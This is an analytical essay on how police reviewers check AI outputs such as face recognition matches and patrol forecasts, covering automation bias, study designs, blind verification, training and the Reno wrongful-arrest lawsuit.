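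On the easier pictures, where the distinguishing features were visible, cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 8% of the trials with wrong AI advice, compared with 18% for the public. Both figures are adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, while the public hardly distinguished between well-tested and less-tested advisers.

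This is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and a statistical adjustment may not fully correct for this gap in accuracy. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and experience with AI has grown since then.

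By the researchers' count, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably doesn't show widespread distrust of AI. The public sample saw five easier pictures each and received AI advice on about 45% of them, or roughly 1,580 trials in total, which is close to the researchers' count of 1,592. Their figure therefore seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

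The study also did not measure selective agreement. The researchers counted automation bias only when someone changed an answer to match wrong advice, so they did not count cases where someone kept a wrong first answer that the advice confirmed.

### The experiment with Dutch police officers

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested whether police officers defer to AI advice or follow it mainly when it fits their professional judgement. Contacts in four local departments sent an online survey to about 400 Dutch street officers, and 124 completed enough of it to be included. Officers read up to three short scenarios about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, which produced 294 responses in total.

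In every scenario the offenders had just fled, and the officer had to choose between two places to intercept them. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two. The researchers had already interviewed officers to learn which place they would favour. For example, officers said that people who rob cash machines almost always escape by the motorway in fast cars, so the place near the motorway fitted their judgement. The survey assigned the recommendations at random, and some came with a short explanation.

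Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. When the recommendation fitted their judgement, average trust was 5.26 without an explanation and 5.25 with one. When it conflicted with their judgement, the averages were 4.73 and 4.98. The difference between fitting and conflicting recommendations was statistically significant, but the effect of explanations was not. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues concluded that officers follow AI when it confirms what they already thought, rather than trusting it blindly.

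The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Even advice that conflicted with officers' judgement received a trust score above 4, the middle of the scale. Trust was also only weakly related to whether officers followed the advice. The paper's regression predicts that an officer with average trust in advice that matched their judgement would follow it about 59% of the time, compared with about 57% for an officer with average trust in conflicting advice. The real gap may be larger, because an officer can reject advice without considering it untrustworthy, but the paper does not directly compare how often officers followed each kind.

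The researchers also had some officers choose a location without advice, but left this group out of the analysis because they could not use it to test their hypotheses. Including it would have helped show how far the recommendations moved officers away from the choices they would have made alone.

The main limitation for human review is that the scenarios did not include where the robbers actually went, so an officer who rejected the advice was neither right nor wrong. The researchers varied whether the advice agreed with officers' intuition, not whether it was true. They therefore cannot calculate a catch rate or a false rejection rate from the results, or show whether officers catch errors.

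Selten and colleagues nevertheless infer that officers can correct faulty AI recommendations, at least to some extent. A study testing that claim would need to include wrong advice that fits officers' intuition and right advice that conflicts with it, as well as the easier combinations.

Selective agreement is more troubling when the existing belief is a stereotype. In experiments that Selten and colleagues discuss, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people predictions about how well teachers would perform, along with evidence that contradicted the predictions. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and this effect did not differ significantly between algorithmic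 and human predictions.

This pattern did not appear in a later experiment in the same series, with Dutch civil servants. That experiment was run soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. It is therefore uncertain whether officials normally follow advice in this selective way.

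### When the officer and the system share a bias

Officers' willingness to reject a system's matches is a safeguard only if the matches they reject tend to be wrong. An officer who rejects whatever contradicts a hunch will meet this condition only if the hunch tends to be right when the system is wrong.

Consider an officer who catches 80% of wrong matches to people he would not otherwise suspect, but only 20% of wrong matches to people he is already inclined to suspect. How much protection he provides depends on where the system makes its mistakes:

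| | Errors spread evenly | Errors mostly on people he suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches to people he is inclined to suspect | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, caught (20%) | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong matches to other people | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, caught (80%) | 40 | 16 |
| Total caught, of 100 | 50 | 32 |

The officer is equally sceptical in both columns. His catch rate falls from 50% to 32% because the system in the right-hand column makes more of the mistakes he tends to miss. Of the 68 wrong matches he misses there, 64 are to people he was already inclined to suspect.

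A system that learns from police records is likely to share officers' biases. A forecast based on past arrests will tend to send patrols to places where officers have already made many arrests, and officers' sense of where crime happens comes partly from patrolling those same places. Selten and colleagues warn that officers will not correct errors that match their own biased judgement, and that an unbiased system may fail to persuade officers whose judgement is biased.

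Agreement can also make an officer too confident. If an officer and a system each pick the right one of two locations 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree they are right about 84% of the time. If the system has instead learned the officer's own habits and always makes the same choice, the chance of being right when they agree is still 70%. The officer may be unable to tell these situations apart, and could feel in both that a second source has confirmed the hunch.

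Officers can also do harm by rejecting a correct output. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead. A detective who is sure of a suspect might similarly ignore a search result that points to someone else.

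Still, an officer's disagreement can be valuable when it rests on facts the system lacked. An officer who knows that roadworks have closed the route to the motorway has a good reason to reject advice to wait there. The system's training data could not have included the closure, so the officer is unlikely to be wrong in the same cases as the system. A hunch that a certain kind of person usually commits this kind of crime is much less useful, because the system may well have learned the same pattern.

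### Where each failure is more likely

None of these experiments tested both failures in officers doing real police work, but they suggest where to expect each one. Automation bias seems most likely when the reviewer starts with no opinion, the system is usually right, and checking takes effort. Live face recognition fits these conditions well. The officer has probably never seen the passer-by before, nearly all the earlier alerts may have been correct, and finding contrary evidence means stopping someone to ask questions. Skitka's later studies suggest that the bias weakens when the contrary evidence is directly in front of the reviewer.

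Selective agreement requires an existing opinion, so it is more likely when experienced officers judge people and places they know, particularly if nobody will soon find out whether the officer was right. An officer who already has a view about a suspect's risk of reoffending, or about which streets need a patrol, can accept a score or forecast that fits that view and explain away one that does not.

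Officers who trust their own judgement in the first year of using a system could defer to it more after several years of mostly good advice. Selten and colleagues point out that AI is fairly new in front-line public services and that automation bias mainly occurs in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems.

Both failures can affect the same decision. A detective looks through a candidate list, passes over three strangers and stops at a man he arrested last year. His suspicion led him to pick that face, but he then treats the software's match as independent support for that suspicion and does not check where the man was on the night of the offence.

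## What the reviewer sees, and in what order

A police force can control what its reviewers see before they decide more easily than it can change how they think. Many face recognition systems immediately show the examiner a list of faces with a score, and sometimes a criminal record, beside each one. The examiner therefore knows which face the software scored highest before comparing them. Experiments on face and fingerprint matching suggest that this makes the examiner's review a weaker check on the software. They also provide some evidence, of uneven quality, about what to do instead.

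### When the answer comes first

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin analyse the answers of 343 volunteers who judged whether each of 12 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers saw only the photographs. The rest also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", that supposedly came from a computer or another human. The labels were right half the time. When the photographs showed two different people, volunteers wrongly called them a match 19% of the time with no label, 25% of the time with the label "same person", and 17% of the time with the label "different people".

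The labels might have distracted volunteers from the faces, or they might have changed how much resemblance volunteers required before saying yes. Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate these possibilities. The method uses the share of true matches that people accept, *H*, and the share of false matches that they accept, *F*. A function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, the ability to tell matches from non-matches, is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). The criterion, the amount of resemblance a person requires, is −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

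Sensitivity was 1.38 when the software's answer was "different people" and 1.24 when it was "same person", a difference that could easily be chance. The criterion, which reflects how much resemblance people require before accepting a match, changed more clearly, falling from 0.27 to 0.05. In the middle of the answer scale, this shift was large enough to turn "I am not sure" into "I am somewhat certain this is the same person". An examiner who knows that the software's answer was "same person" can therefore study a wrong match closely and still accept it.

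These volunteers were asked to give their own judgement, but nobody told them to ignore the labels. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) warned 30 students that some labels were wrong and told them to ignore the labels. They told another 30 students to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong, though most were right. The table gives the share of correct answers.

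| Instruction and type of pair | Right label | Label "unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels: same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels: different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check carefully: same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check carefully: different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The students could not fully ignore the labels even when they tried. The instruction to check the labels is closer to what a police force would tell its reviewers, and wrong labels seemed to cause more mistakes under that instruction, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The 48% is also a rough figure, because each student saw only three pairs of different people with a wrong label. A third group saw no wrong labels for the first two thirds of the task. When wrong labels then appeared, these students made more mistakes on them than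 the students who had tried to ignore the labels.

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, object that the fictitious systems in both these studies were much less accurate than real ones and made their mistakes on randomly chosen pairs. Real systems tend to make mistakes on pairs of people who look alike.

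Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, avoided this problem by using predictions from real software, which was correct on 92.9% of their pairs. They ran three experiments with 247 participants and registered their plans in advance. In the first experiment, people generally did better with the software's predictions than without them, but when a prediction was wrong, they did worse than people who had no prediction. In the third experiment, performance was 29.2% lower on pairs with wrong predictions than on pairs with right ones.

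On average, people working with the software did not beat the software alone in any of the three experiments. They accepted many of its mistakes and rejected some of its correct answers. Some individuals beat it, including 30 of the 94 people in the first experiment when they worked without help.

Reviewers might at least be expected to catch obvious errors. Carragher and Hancock tested this by giving one group a system that was wrong only about pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly by themselves. Anyone who trusted their own eyes on those pairs and followed the system on the rest would have beaten it comfortably. The system alone was right 90.5% of the time. Participants improved from 75.3% without it to 82.9% with it, but did not catch up. (The researchers had to assign the errors themselves, because the real software on which they based the system made none in this test.)

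A reviewer who sees the software's answer and then looks at the same two pictures will probably not add much accuracy. But these experiments don't justify letting police act on matches without a human reviewer, because the photographs were much clearer than most CCTV images and participants had no information beyond the two faces.

### Scores, criminal records and list order

A candidate list gives the reviewer more information than a yes or no. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 members of the public to act as examiners in an online experiment run from Towson University in Maryland. In each of two searches, participants compared a surveillance image of an offender with three candidates, all presumably innocent, rated how similar each face was, and then named one candidate or answered "none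 of them".

In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they randomly assigned each candidate a piece of personal history instead.

| Detail beside the face | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of misidentifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
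| | | |
| Past convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| Already in prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the US Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

People rated the same face as more like the offender when the score beside it was 98 than when it was 84. In the search with scores, 110 people (73.8%) named an innocent man, and they spread their choices almost evenly across the three scores. The experiment therefore shows that scores affect how similar two faces look, but not that they affect whom a reviewer names. It also had no group without scores, so it cannot show whether seeing three high scores made people more willing to name somebody.

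Personal history did affect the choices. In that search, 84 people (56.8%) named an innocent man, and about half of them chose the one with past convictions. Twenty-two chose the man who was already in prison when the crime happened. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed that he had been in prison but didn't notice when, and took his imprisonment as a sign of guilt.

Participants in this experiment may not have paid close attention. At the end, they had to pick out the true statements from a list of six about what they had seen, and only 21 of the 149 (14.1%) made fewer than two mistakes. The researchers had planned to exclude everyone else, but kept them after seeing how many had failed. Inattention usually makes an effect look smaller, so paid examiners might respond more strongly to scores and records, or they might be more careful. The comparison between the two searches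 is also uncertain because the search with scores used only White faces and the other used only Black faces.

The order of a list can influence professionals too. *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) studied the ranked lists that automated fingerprint searches return. The project's technical report, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim), describes giving thousands of these lists to 23 fingerprint examiners during their normal casework. The researchers had rearranged the lists, so the print at the top was not necessarily the one the software had ranked most similar. According to Stewart and Kukucka, examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

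Some fingerprint software also adds a verdict. The State of Maine's *Entering and Searching Prints in Case AFIS* (2024), a laboratory procedure, explains that the software labels every result with a score above 3,500 "IDENT" and gives it a green check mark. The laboratory describes this cut-off as "relatively arbitrary". The green check mark closely resembles the green "same person" labels that shifted the volunteers' judgements of faces.

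### Judging before seeing the answer

The most direct remedy is for the reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the system's answer. The system cannot influence that judgement, but it can still influence the final decision if the reviewer is free to change that judgement afterwards.

*Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 320 people judged each pair of faces before seeing the software's suggestion and similarity score, and could then revise their answer. On ordinary pairs, a system that was right 95% of the time raised average accuracy from 71% to 80%, while one that was right 5% of the time lowered it from 64% to 61%. People mostly kept their own answers when the less accurate system contradicted them.

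On hard pairs, the bad system lowered accuracy from 54% to 38%, while the good one raised it only from 58% to 65%. Participants with hard pairs rated the two systems about equally useful, so they apparently could not tell that the bad one was nearly always wrong. Judging first seems to give little protection when reviewers are unsure, as they often will be with poor CCTV images.

These figures warrant caution because only 20 people took part in each version. The experiment also cannot show whether judging first was better than the usual order, because nobody saw the suggestion first. Kokje and colleagues describe the evidence that judging first reduces over-reliance as preliminary. They add that early studies of face matching found changes in people's confidence and how they relied on the AI, but no significant change in overall accuracy.

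Recording the reviewer's first answer also helps even when the reviewer goes along with the software. A supervisor can see every case in which the reviewer said "different people" and then changed to "same person" after seeing the software's answer. The reviewer made that change because of the software rather than the faces, so a force could send those cases to someone else before anyone acts on them.

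Another option is to never show the reviewer the system's answer and to combine the two judgements by formula. Carragher and Hancock cite research in which a weighted average of independent human and software judgements was more accurate than either alone. They recommend testing this approach, provided the person can still flag a glaring error by the software.

Neither approach works if the reviewer can guess the system's result. An examiner who receives only pairs that the software rated as similar knows the result without seeing a score. To prevent this, a force would have to mix in pairs that the software had rejected, which takes examiner time. Hiding the result is even harder with live cameras, because an officer who gets an alert already knows it.

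Examiners can, however, judge the crime-scene image before they see any candidate. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim asked examiners whether crime-scene prints were good enough to compare. Examiners were more inclined to say yes if they could also see a comparison print from a different finger, even when the crime-scene print was highly unsuitable. Seeing a clear print seems to make people see detail in a poor one that isn't there. The same could happen with faces, so an examiner should decide whether a blurred image is usable, and note its visible features, before opening the candidate list.

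*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes a fingerprint unit, the NPN, that already works in this order. Its examiners see the reference print only after finishing their analysis of the mark from the scene.

### Hiding scores and shuffling lists

A police force probably loses little by hiding similarity scores from reviewers. In the third experiment by Kokje and colleagues, participants saw either a plain "match" or "mismatch" prediction or the same prediction with a similarity percentage. The percentage improved performance by only 1.13% overall, and not at all when the prediction was wrong. It also made people more certain of their answers. Carragher and Hancock found no benefit from adding a similarity value to the system's decision.

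The scores contain useful information, but it may be better not to show them to the examiner. In the same experiment by Kokje and colleagues, the software's wrong predictions tended to have scores close to the cut-off between match and mismatch. A force could automatically send borderline matches for a longer examination without showing anyone the score. Examiners would also have to give some clear matches the longer examination, or they could infer from it that a score was borderline.

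Shuffling the list is meant to stop examiners from favouring the software's first choice. The fingerprint test suggests that shuffling is not enough by itself, since examiners still favoured whatever was at the top of the out-of-order lists. Shuffling without telling examiners could make the results worse. If the software usually ranks the true match first, a random order will often move it down the list, where a tired examiner gives it less attention. Examiners need to know that the order means nothing, and should probably have to record a decision about every candidate. The NPN is considering both hiding the score and shuffling the list, but Gibb and Riemen say the strategy needs more research.

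Stewart and Kukucka borrow further ideas from research on identity parades. The software could remind examiners that the offender may not be on the list, and show the candidates one at a time so that examiners do not just choose the closest match in the group. In a good identity parade, most of the people are known to be innocent, so a witness who picks one of them has clearly made a mistake. Every face on a candidate list is a potential suspect, so no choice is obviously wrong. A force could add lookalikes known to be innocent, such as people who died before the crime, so that choosing one would immediately be recognizable as a mistake.

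### Withholding irrelevant case facts

Reviewers can also learn too much about the case. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* recounts how the psychologist Itiel Dror secretly gave five fingerprint experts pairs of prints that they had declared matches years earlier, along with new, misleading information about the case. Most of the five changed their minds. In a related experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

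A confession or an alibi is highly relevant to whether the police should arrest a man, but it doesn't change what his face looks like, so there is reason to hide it even from an examiner whose job is to prevent a wrongful arrest. If an examiner hears of a confession and then finds a match, the investigator may count them as two pieces of evidence, even though the match came partly from the confession.

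The solution is for the examiner to compare the images without knowing the case, and for the investigator to then weigh the result against everything else, including whether a candidate was in prison at the time. Stewart and Kukucka recommend a general procedure called Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded, in which reviewers never receive facts that are irrelevant to their decision. They see relevant facts that could bias them as late as possible, and they document any change of mind that follows.

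Hiding the case file does not remove every influence. In *Putting bias into context* (2016), the familiarity of the fingerprints still affected accuracy after the experimenters withheld all outside information about the case. A small police force would have a similar problem with faces, since an examiner may recognise a man from an earlier investigation even if the screen does not show his name.

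### Do explanations help?

A force could give reviewers more information instead of hiding it, by having the system explain its answers in the hope that reviewers will notice when the reasons are bad. In the survey of Dutch street officers, short explanations had no significant effect on trust.

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested longer explanations on 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose a crime hotspot to patrol. They then saw an AI assistant's choice and made a final decision. Depending on the group, the assistant explained its choice in text, in pictures, in both or not at all. The explanations covered things like crime history, weather, escape routes and the assistant's confidence.

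No type of explanation made people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Officers who received both text and pictures had more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other groups, but their decisions were no better. Each group had only three officers, so the difference in trust is weak evidence of an effect.

Accuracy was also low in absolute terms. Officers chose the right hotspot in about four of eight rounds, and members of the public in about three. The assistant was right in four rounds by design, so participants could have done as well as the officers by accepting every suggestion. The investigation notes pointed to the right place in five rounds, so following the notes and ignoring the assistant would have been slightly better. However, the task was artificial because the researchers decided in advance which hotspots would count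 as right, and it is unclear how much a careful participant could have worked out.

Explanations may fail because they take effort to check. Twelve members of the public said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they went along with the assistant. An explanation also usually draws on the same data as the answer. If biased arrest records have led a system to pick the wrong street, an explanation that cites "historical crime data" will sound reasonable and repeat the mistake. An explanation seems more likely to help if it makes a claim the reviewer can check outside the system, such as that the road to the motorway is open.

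### Two reviewers

In the text of the EU AI Act published by the European Commission, Article 14(5) says that two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must have "separately verified and confirmed" a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it.

Systems used for policing, borders, migration or asylum are exempt from the two-reviewer rule only if EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. A police force therefore cannot exempt itself for convenience. But a national parliament could exempt all the country's police forces, and the article does not define what would make the rule disproportionate.

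How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether they know the first reviewer's decision. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, misses 30% of wrong matches. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of wrong matches. But if the second reviewer knows that the first approved the match, and as a result misses 80% of the errors the first one missed, both miss 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%, which is not much better than the 30% that one reviewer misses alone.

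Hiding the first answer does not make mistakes fully independent, because some lookalikes would fool almost anyone. For example, if each of two reviewers misses 10% of the easier half of wrong matches and 50% of the harder half, each misses 30% overall. Both miss 1% of the easier half and 25% of the harder half, which averages 13%, compared with 9% if their mistakes were fully independent.

| Arrangement | Wrong matches that get through, per 100 |
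|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 |
| Two reviewers, the second knowing that the first approved | 24 |
| Two reviewers who do not know each other's answers but struggle with the same faces | 13 |
| Two reviewers with fully independent mistakes | 9 |

The 80% is an assumption, and the true figure for police examiners could be lower. The best evidence that a colleague's answer has some effect comes from Howard and colleagues. More of their volunteers distrusted other people than computers to identify faces (18% against 8%), but labels from each influenced them almost equally. Changing the label from "different people" to "same person" raised wrong matches by 8.3 percentage points when the label supposedly came from a human and by 8.7 points when it supposedly came from a computer. These effects are much smaller than the one in the example, but the volunteers judged a fixed set of pairs, not just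 those that had already fooled a colleague.

Requiring two approvals also means rejecting more correct matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of them, and their mistakes are independent, the pair rejects 19%. A police force may accept that when the next step is an arrest, but not when an analyst only wants a list of leads.

The second reviewer should work without knowing what the first one decided, a practice called blind verification. If the second reviewer receives only approved matches, they can infer the first reviewer's answer even if the form leaves out that person's name and decision. The force therefore has to include some matches that the first reviewer rejected. An office that handles photograph searches can arrange this fairly easily, but two officers standing beside the same camera van, looking at the same alert, will find it hard not to learn what the other thinks.

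## Skill and training

Hiding the software's answer from reviewers only helps if they can judge well on their own. Police forces often say that training ensures this, but "training" can mean three different things: developing skill at the task itself, such as telling two similar strangers apart; learning how the system fails, for example that a "100% match" may be a lookalike; or practicing rejecting wrong outputs. An officer can understand false matches and still be poor at comparing faces, and a skilled examiner may never have had to overrule a computer.

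### How well people read candidate lists

Passport offices use face recognition to find people who apply for a second passport under another name. The software compares each applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders, and a staff member reviews the closest matches. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested how well people do this, using real photographs and the software used by the Australian Passport Office.

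Each test list showed eight faces that the software had picked from a database of more than a million. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not there.

The first experiment tested 36 students with no time limit. They answered correctly on 45.1% of the lists for adults, 41.1% for adolescents and 39.0% for children. The second experiment included people who did this work professionally, and all participants had 18 seconds per list.

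| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers who used the software at work checked an average of about 60 candidate lists a day. The review staff averaged eight years in the job, yet they did no better than untrained people.

These scores are better than chance, because each list had nine possible answers and random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. However, someone who always answered "not there" would never find anyone but would still get 50% right, more than the review staff did. The kinds of mistakes people made are therefore more useful than their overall scores.

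When the applicant was not on the list, the examiners correctly said so about 25 percentage points more often than the other groups. When the applicant was on the list, they found the right face about 18 points more often. They overlooked listed applicants as often as the other groups did, so their advantage came from choosing the wrong face less often. In policing, choosing the wrong face leads officers to an innocent person.

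Accuracy was not significantly related to years in the job in either group of staff. One likely reason is that staff seldom find out when they are wrong. A passport officer who overlooks a fraudulent application will probably never hear about it and can repeat the same mistake for years.

These percentages may not hold for police work. The study included only seven examiners, and the software is now more than ten years old. White and colleagues suggested halving the software's benchmark score to estimate the combined accuracy of the software and its user, but that rule only fits the conditions they tested. CCTV images are usually worse than passport photographs, although the study's adult photographs were harder to match because they were taken almost ten years apart on average.

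The results also depend on the database. Participants were slightly more accurate with non-white applicants (52.3%) than with white ones (48.1%), the reverse of earlier findings. White and colleagues suspect that the software found closer lookalikes for white applicants because about three quarters of Australian passport holders are white. A custody database with a different mix of people could produce a different pattern, so a police force should use lists from its own database to test how accurate its reviewers are.

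### Choosing reviewers or teaching them

A detective who receives a candidate list a few times a month has much less practice than the passport staff, and there is little reason to expect the detective to be more skilled. A force that lets whoever is handling the case choose a face from the list should expect many wrong choices. It would do better to have specialists compare the faces and detectives find out where the suspect was at the time of the crime, which they already know how to do.

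How to produce specialists is less clear. The Australian examiners had received more training than the review staff, spent more of their time comparing faces, and discussed their work with each other. But they may have been good at comparing faces to begin with, and stayed in the role because they knew it. The Passport Office had no formal selection process, so White and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

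In 2015, there was little evidence that the standard courses in face comparison worked. Training guidelines existed, but nobody had tested whether they were effective, and some of the methods they recommended had failed to improve accuracy in experiments. Telling people after each answer whether they were right had worked better, as had letting them decide in groups.

White and colleagues instead proposed choosing staff by testing them, and their figures suggest that this could achieve a lot. Scores among the passport officers ranged from 20% to 85%. For the review staff alone, the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, was 15.9 percentage points. The best quarter of a normal distribution averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. If the review staff's scores were roughly normal, the best quarter of them would average

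48.1 + (1.27 × 15.9) ≈ 68%.

This is almost the same as the specialist examiners' 69%, and a force could achieve it by selecting staff with a 40-minute test, without teaching them anything. The chosen staff would probably do slightly worse on a second test because some were lucky on the first, but luck has little effect on scores over 180 lists.

A police force that can afford either a short course for all its detectives or a test to find the best few should probably choose the test. It could then give those few regular feedback, which seems to help and which most of them will not get from the job.

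Wrong advice from an AI system can mislead even skilled reviewers. In *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, Ng (2024) gave face-matching professionals and novices AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Both groups were less accurate on the trials with wrong advice, even though they also trusted the AI less on those trials and so seem to have sensed a problem.

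Skill is still useful, because a professional who starts well ahead of a novice can lose some accuracy and still be ahead. But having good examiners does not justify a force showing them the software's answer first. In another of Ng's experiments, advice from a less reliable AI made people more inclined to say that two faces matched, whether or not they did.

### What police forces require

The training rules police forces must follow mostly cover knowledge. Washington State's law, for example, does not require reviewers to show they can match faces, so a force could comply by giving a talk to people who would do no better than the students in the Australian study.

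Elsewhere in the United States, much depends on each department's rules, and an officer may not follow them. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a lawsuit against a detective in Florence, Kentucky. According to the complaint, the department's policy allowed officers to use a match only as a lead, but the detective relied on one alone and identified the wrong man as a suspect. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the police department in Reno, Nevada, had no policy on face recognition, even though its officers regularly acted on matches from a local casino.

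### The arrest of Jason Killinger

On 17 September 2023, Jason Killinger, a long-haul driver for UPS, visited the Peppermill casino in Reno during a break. The casino's face recognition system matched him to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Security guards stopped Killinger and called the police, who sent Richard Jager, a new officer.

Killinger was carrying a current Nevada driver's licence with his own name and photograph. He says he also tried to show Jager a UPS pay stub and his vehicle's registration. Jager considered the right explanation. On the body-camera recording quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino*, he says it "could legitimately be you have a doppelgänger running around". But he also says the software reported a 100% match, and that a reasonable person would conclude the pictures all showed one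 man with two identities.

Jager phoned his sergeant about the conflict between the match and the licence. The sergeant told him to arrest Killinger so that the police could check his fingerprints. Jager replied that he suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues licences. The fingerprints proved that Killinger was who he said he was. Accounts of how long the police held him range from about four hours to half a day.

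Jager does not seem to have missed any clue that someone better trained at comparing faces would have caught. The two men looked very much alike, and even an expert might have had trouble telling them apart from photographs. The banned man was shorter, but that would not show in a comparison of two faces. But Jager did not know that face recognition can give a lookalike a very high score. Because he took the match as certain, he had to find another explanation for the licence, and he settled on a corrupt official.

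His earlier experience probably made this worse. Jager says he had made arrests on such matches many times, and Biometric Update puts the number at up to hundreds. Filings by the city's lawyers suggest that police thought the casino's software was "so reliable" that they asked for its help identifying suspects. But if officers treat every match as correct, they will rarely find out about the wrong ones, and the system will seem more reliable than it is.

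At a training session in September 2025, after Killinger had sued, Reno police told officers that face recognition alone does not give them probable cause for an arrest. Jager testified in January 2026 that he had received no training on face recognition and arrests before the incident, and he apologised to Killinger, according to This Is Reno Radio. Killinger's amended complaint says Jager also testified that the arrest should never have happened, because a match needs corroboration and there was none. Jager, who had by then attended a training session, said he would not make the same decision again.

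### The case against the city

The casino settled with Killinger for an undisclosed sum, but the case against the police continues. In late March 2026 the federal judge Miranda Du allowed Killinger to add the city of Reno as a defendant over its alleged failure to train officers. She also ruled that Jager had qualified immunity, which shields American officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law, for the arrest. Killinger is still suing him, alleging excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabrication of evidence.

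The city has no such immunity, but Killinger cannot win against it just by showing that one of its officers made a mistake. He has to show that the city's own policy, custom or lack of training led to the arrest. Jager testified that the department's custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses as identification. This helps Killinger, because the case against the city is stronger if the arrest followed normal practice.

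How common this was is disputed. The lawsuit alleges that Reno officers have made thousands of unlawful arrests based on face recognition, but the firmest number so far is much lower. *Wrongly Arrested Peppermill Casino Guest Seeks Names of 168 Others Flagged* (Conneller, 2026) reports that Killinger has asked the court for the names of 168 people whom police cited or took away after the casino's system identified them. The city objects on privacy grounds and says only 16 of those incidents happened before Killinger's arrest.

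If that is right, then most of Jager's "hundreds" must have involved other businesses, or his estimate was far too high. The date also matters legally, because incidents after September 2023 cannot show that the city had already been warned. They do suggest that police kept acting on the casino's matches after this one had turned out to be wrong. Still, the 168 cases show only how often police relied on the system, not how often it was wrong, since many of those people may really have been banned from the casino.

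The American Civil Liberties Union and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, have since backed Killinger, according to *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026). *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the question of the city's liability had come down to training.

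Another federal judge has since been less lenient towards an individual officer. According to ID Tech, the judge in the Kentucky case refused in November 2026 to give the Florence detective qualified immunity at that stage, and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". That ruling does not bind the court in Nevada.

### Do warnings work?

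Jager's statement that he would now decide differently is believable, since the rule he learned is simple and would have applied directly to Killinger. It is weaker evidence that he would catch the next wrong match, because he was a defendant talking about a case whose answer he already knew. The rule also would not have been enough if his sergeant had still told him to make the arrest, so supervisors need the same training.

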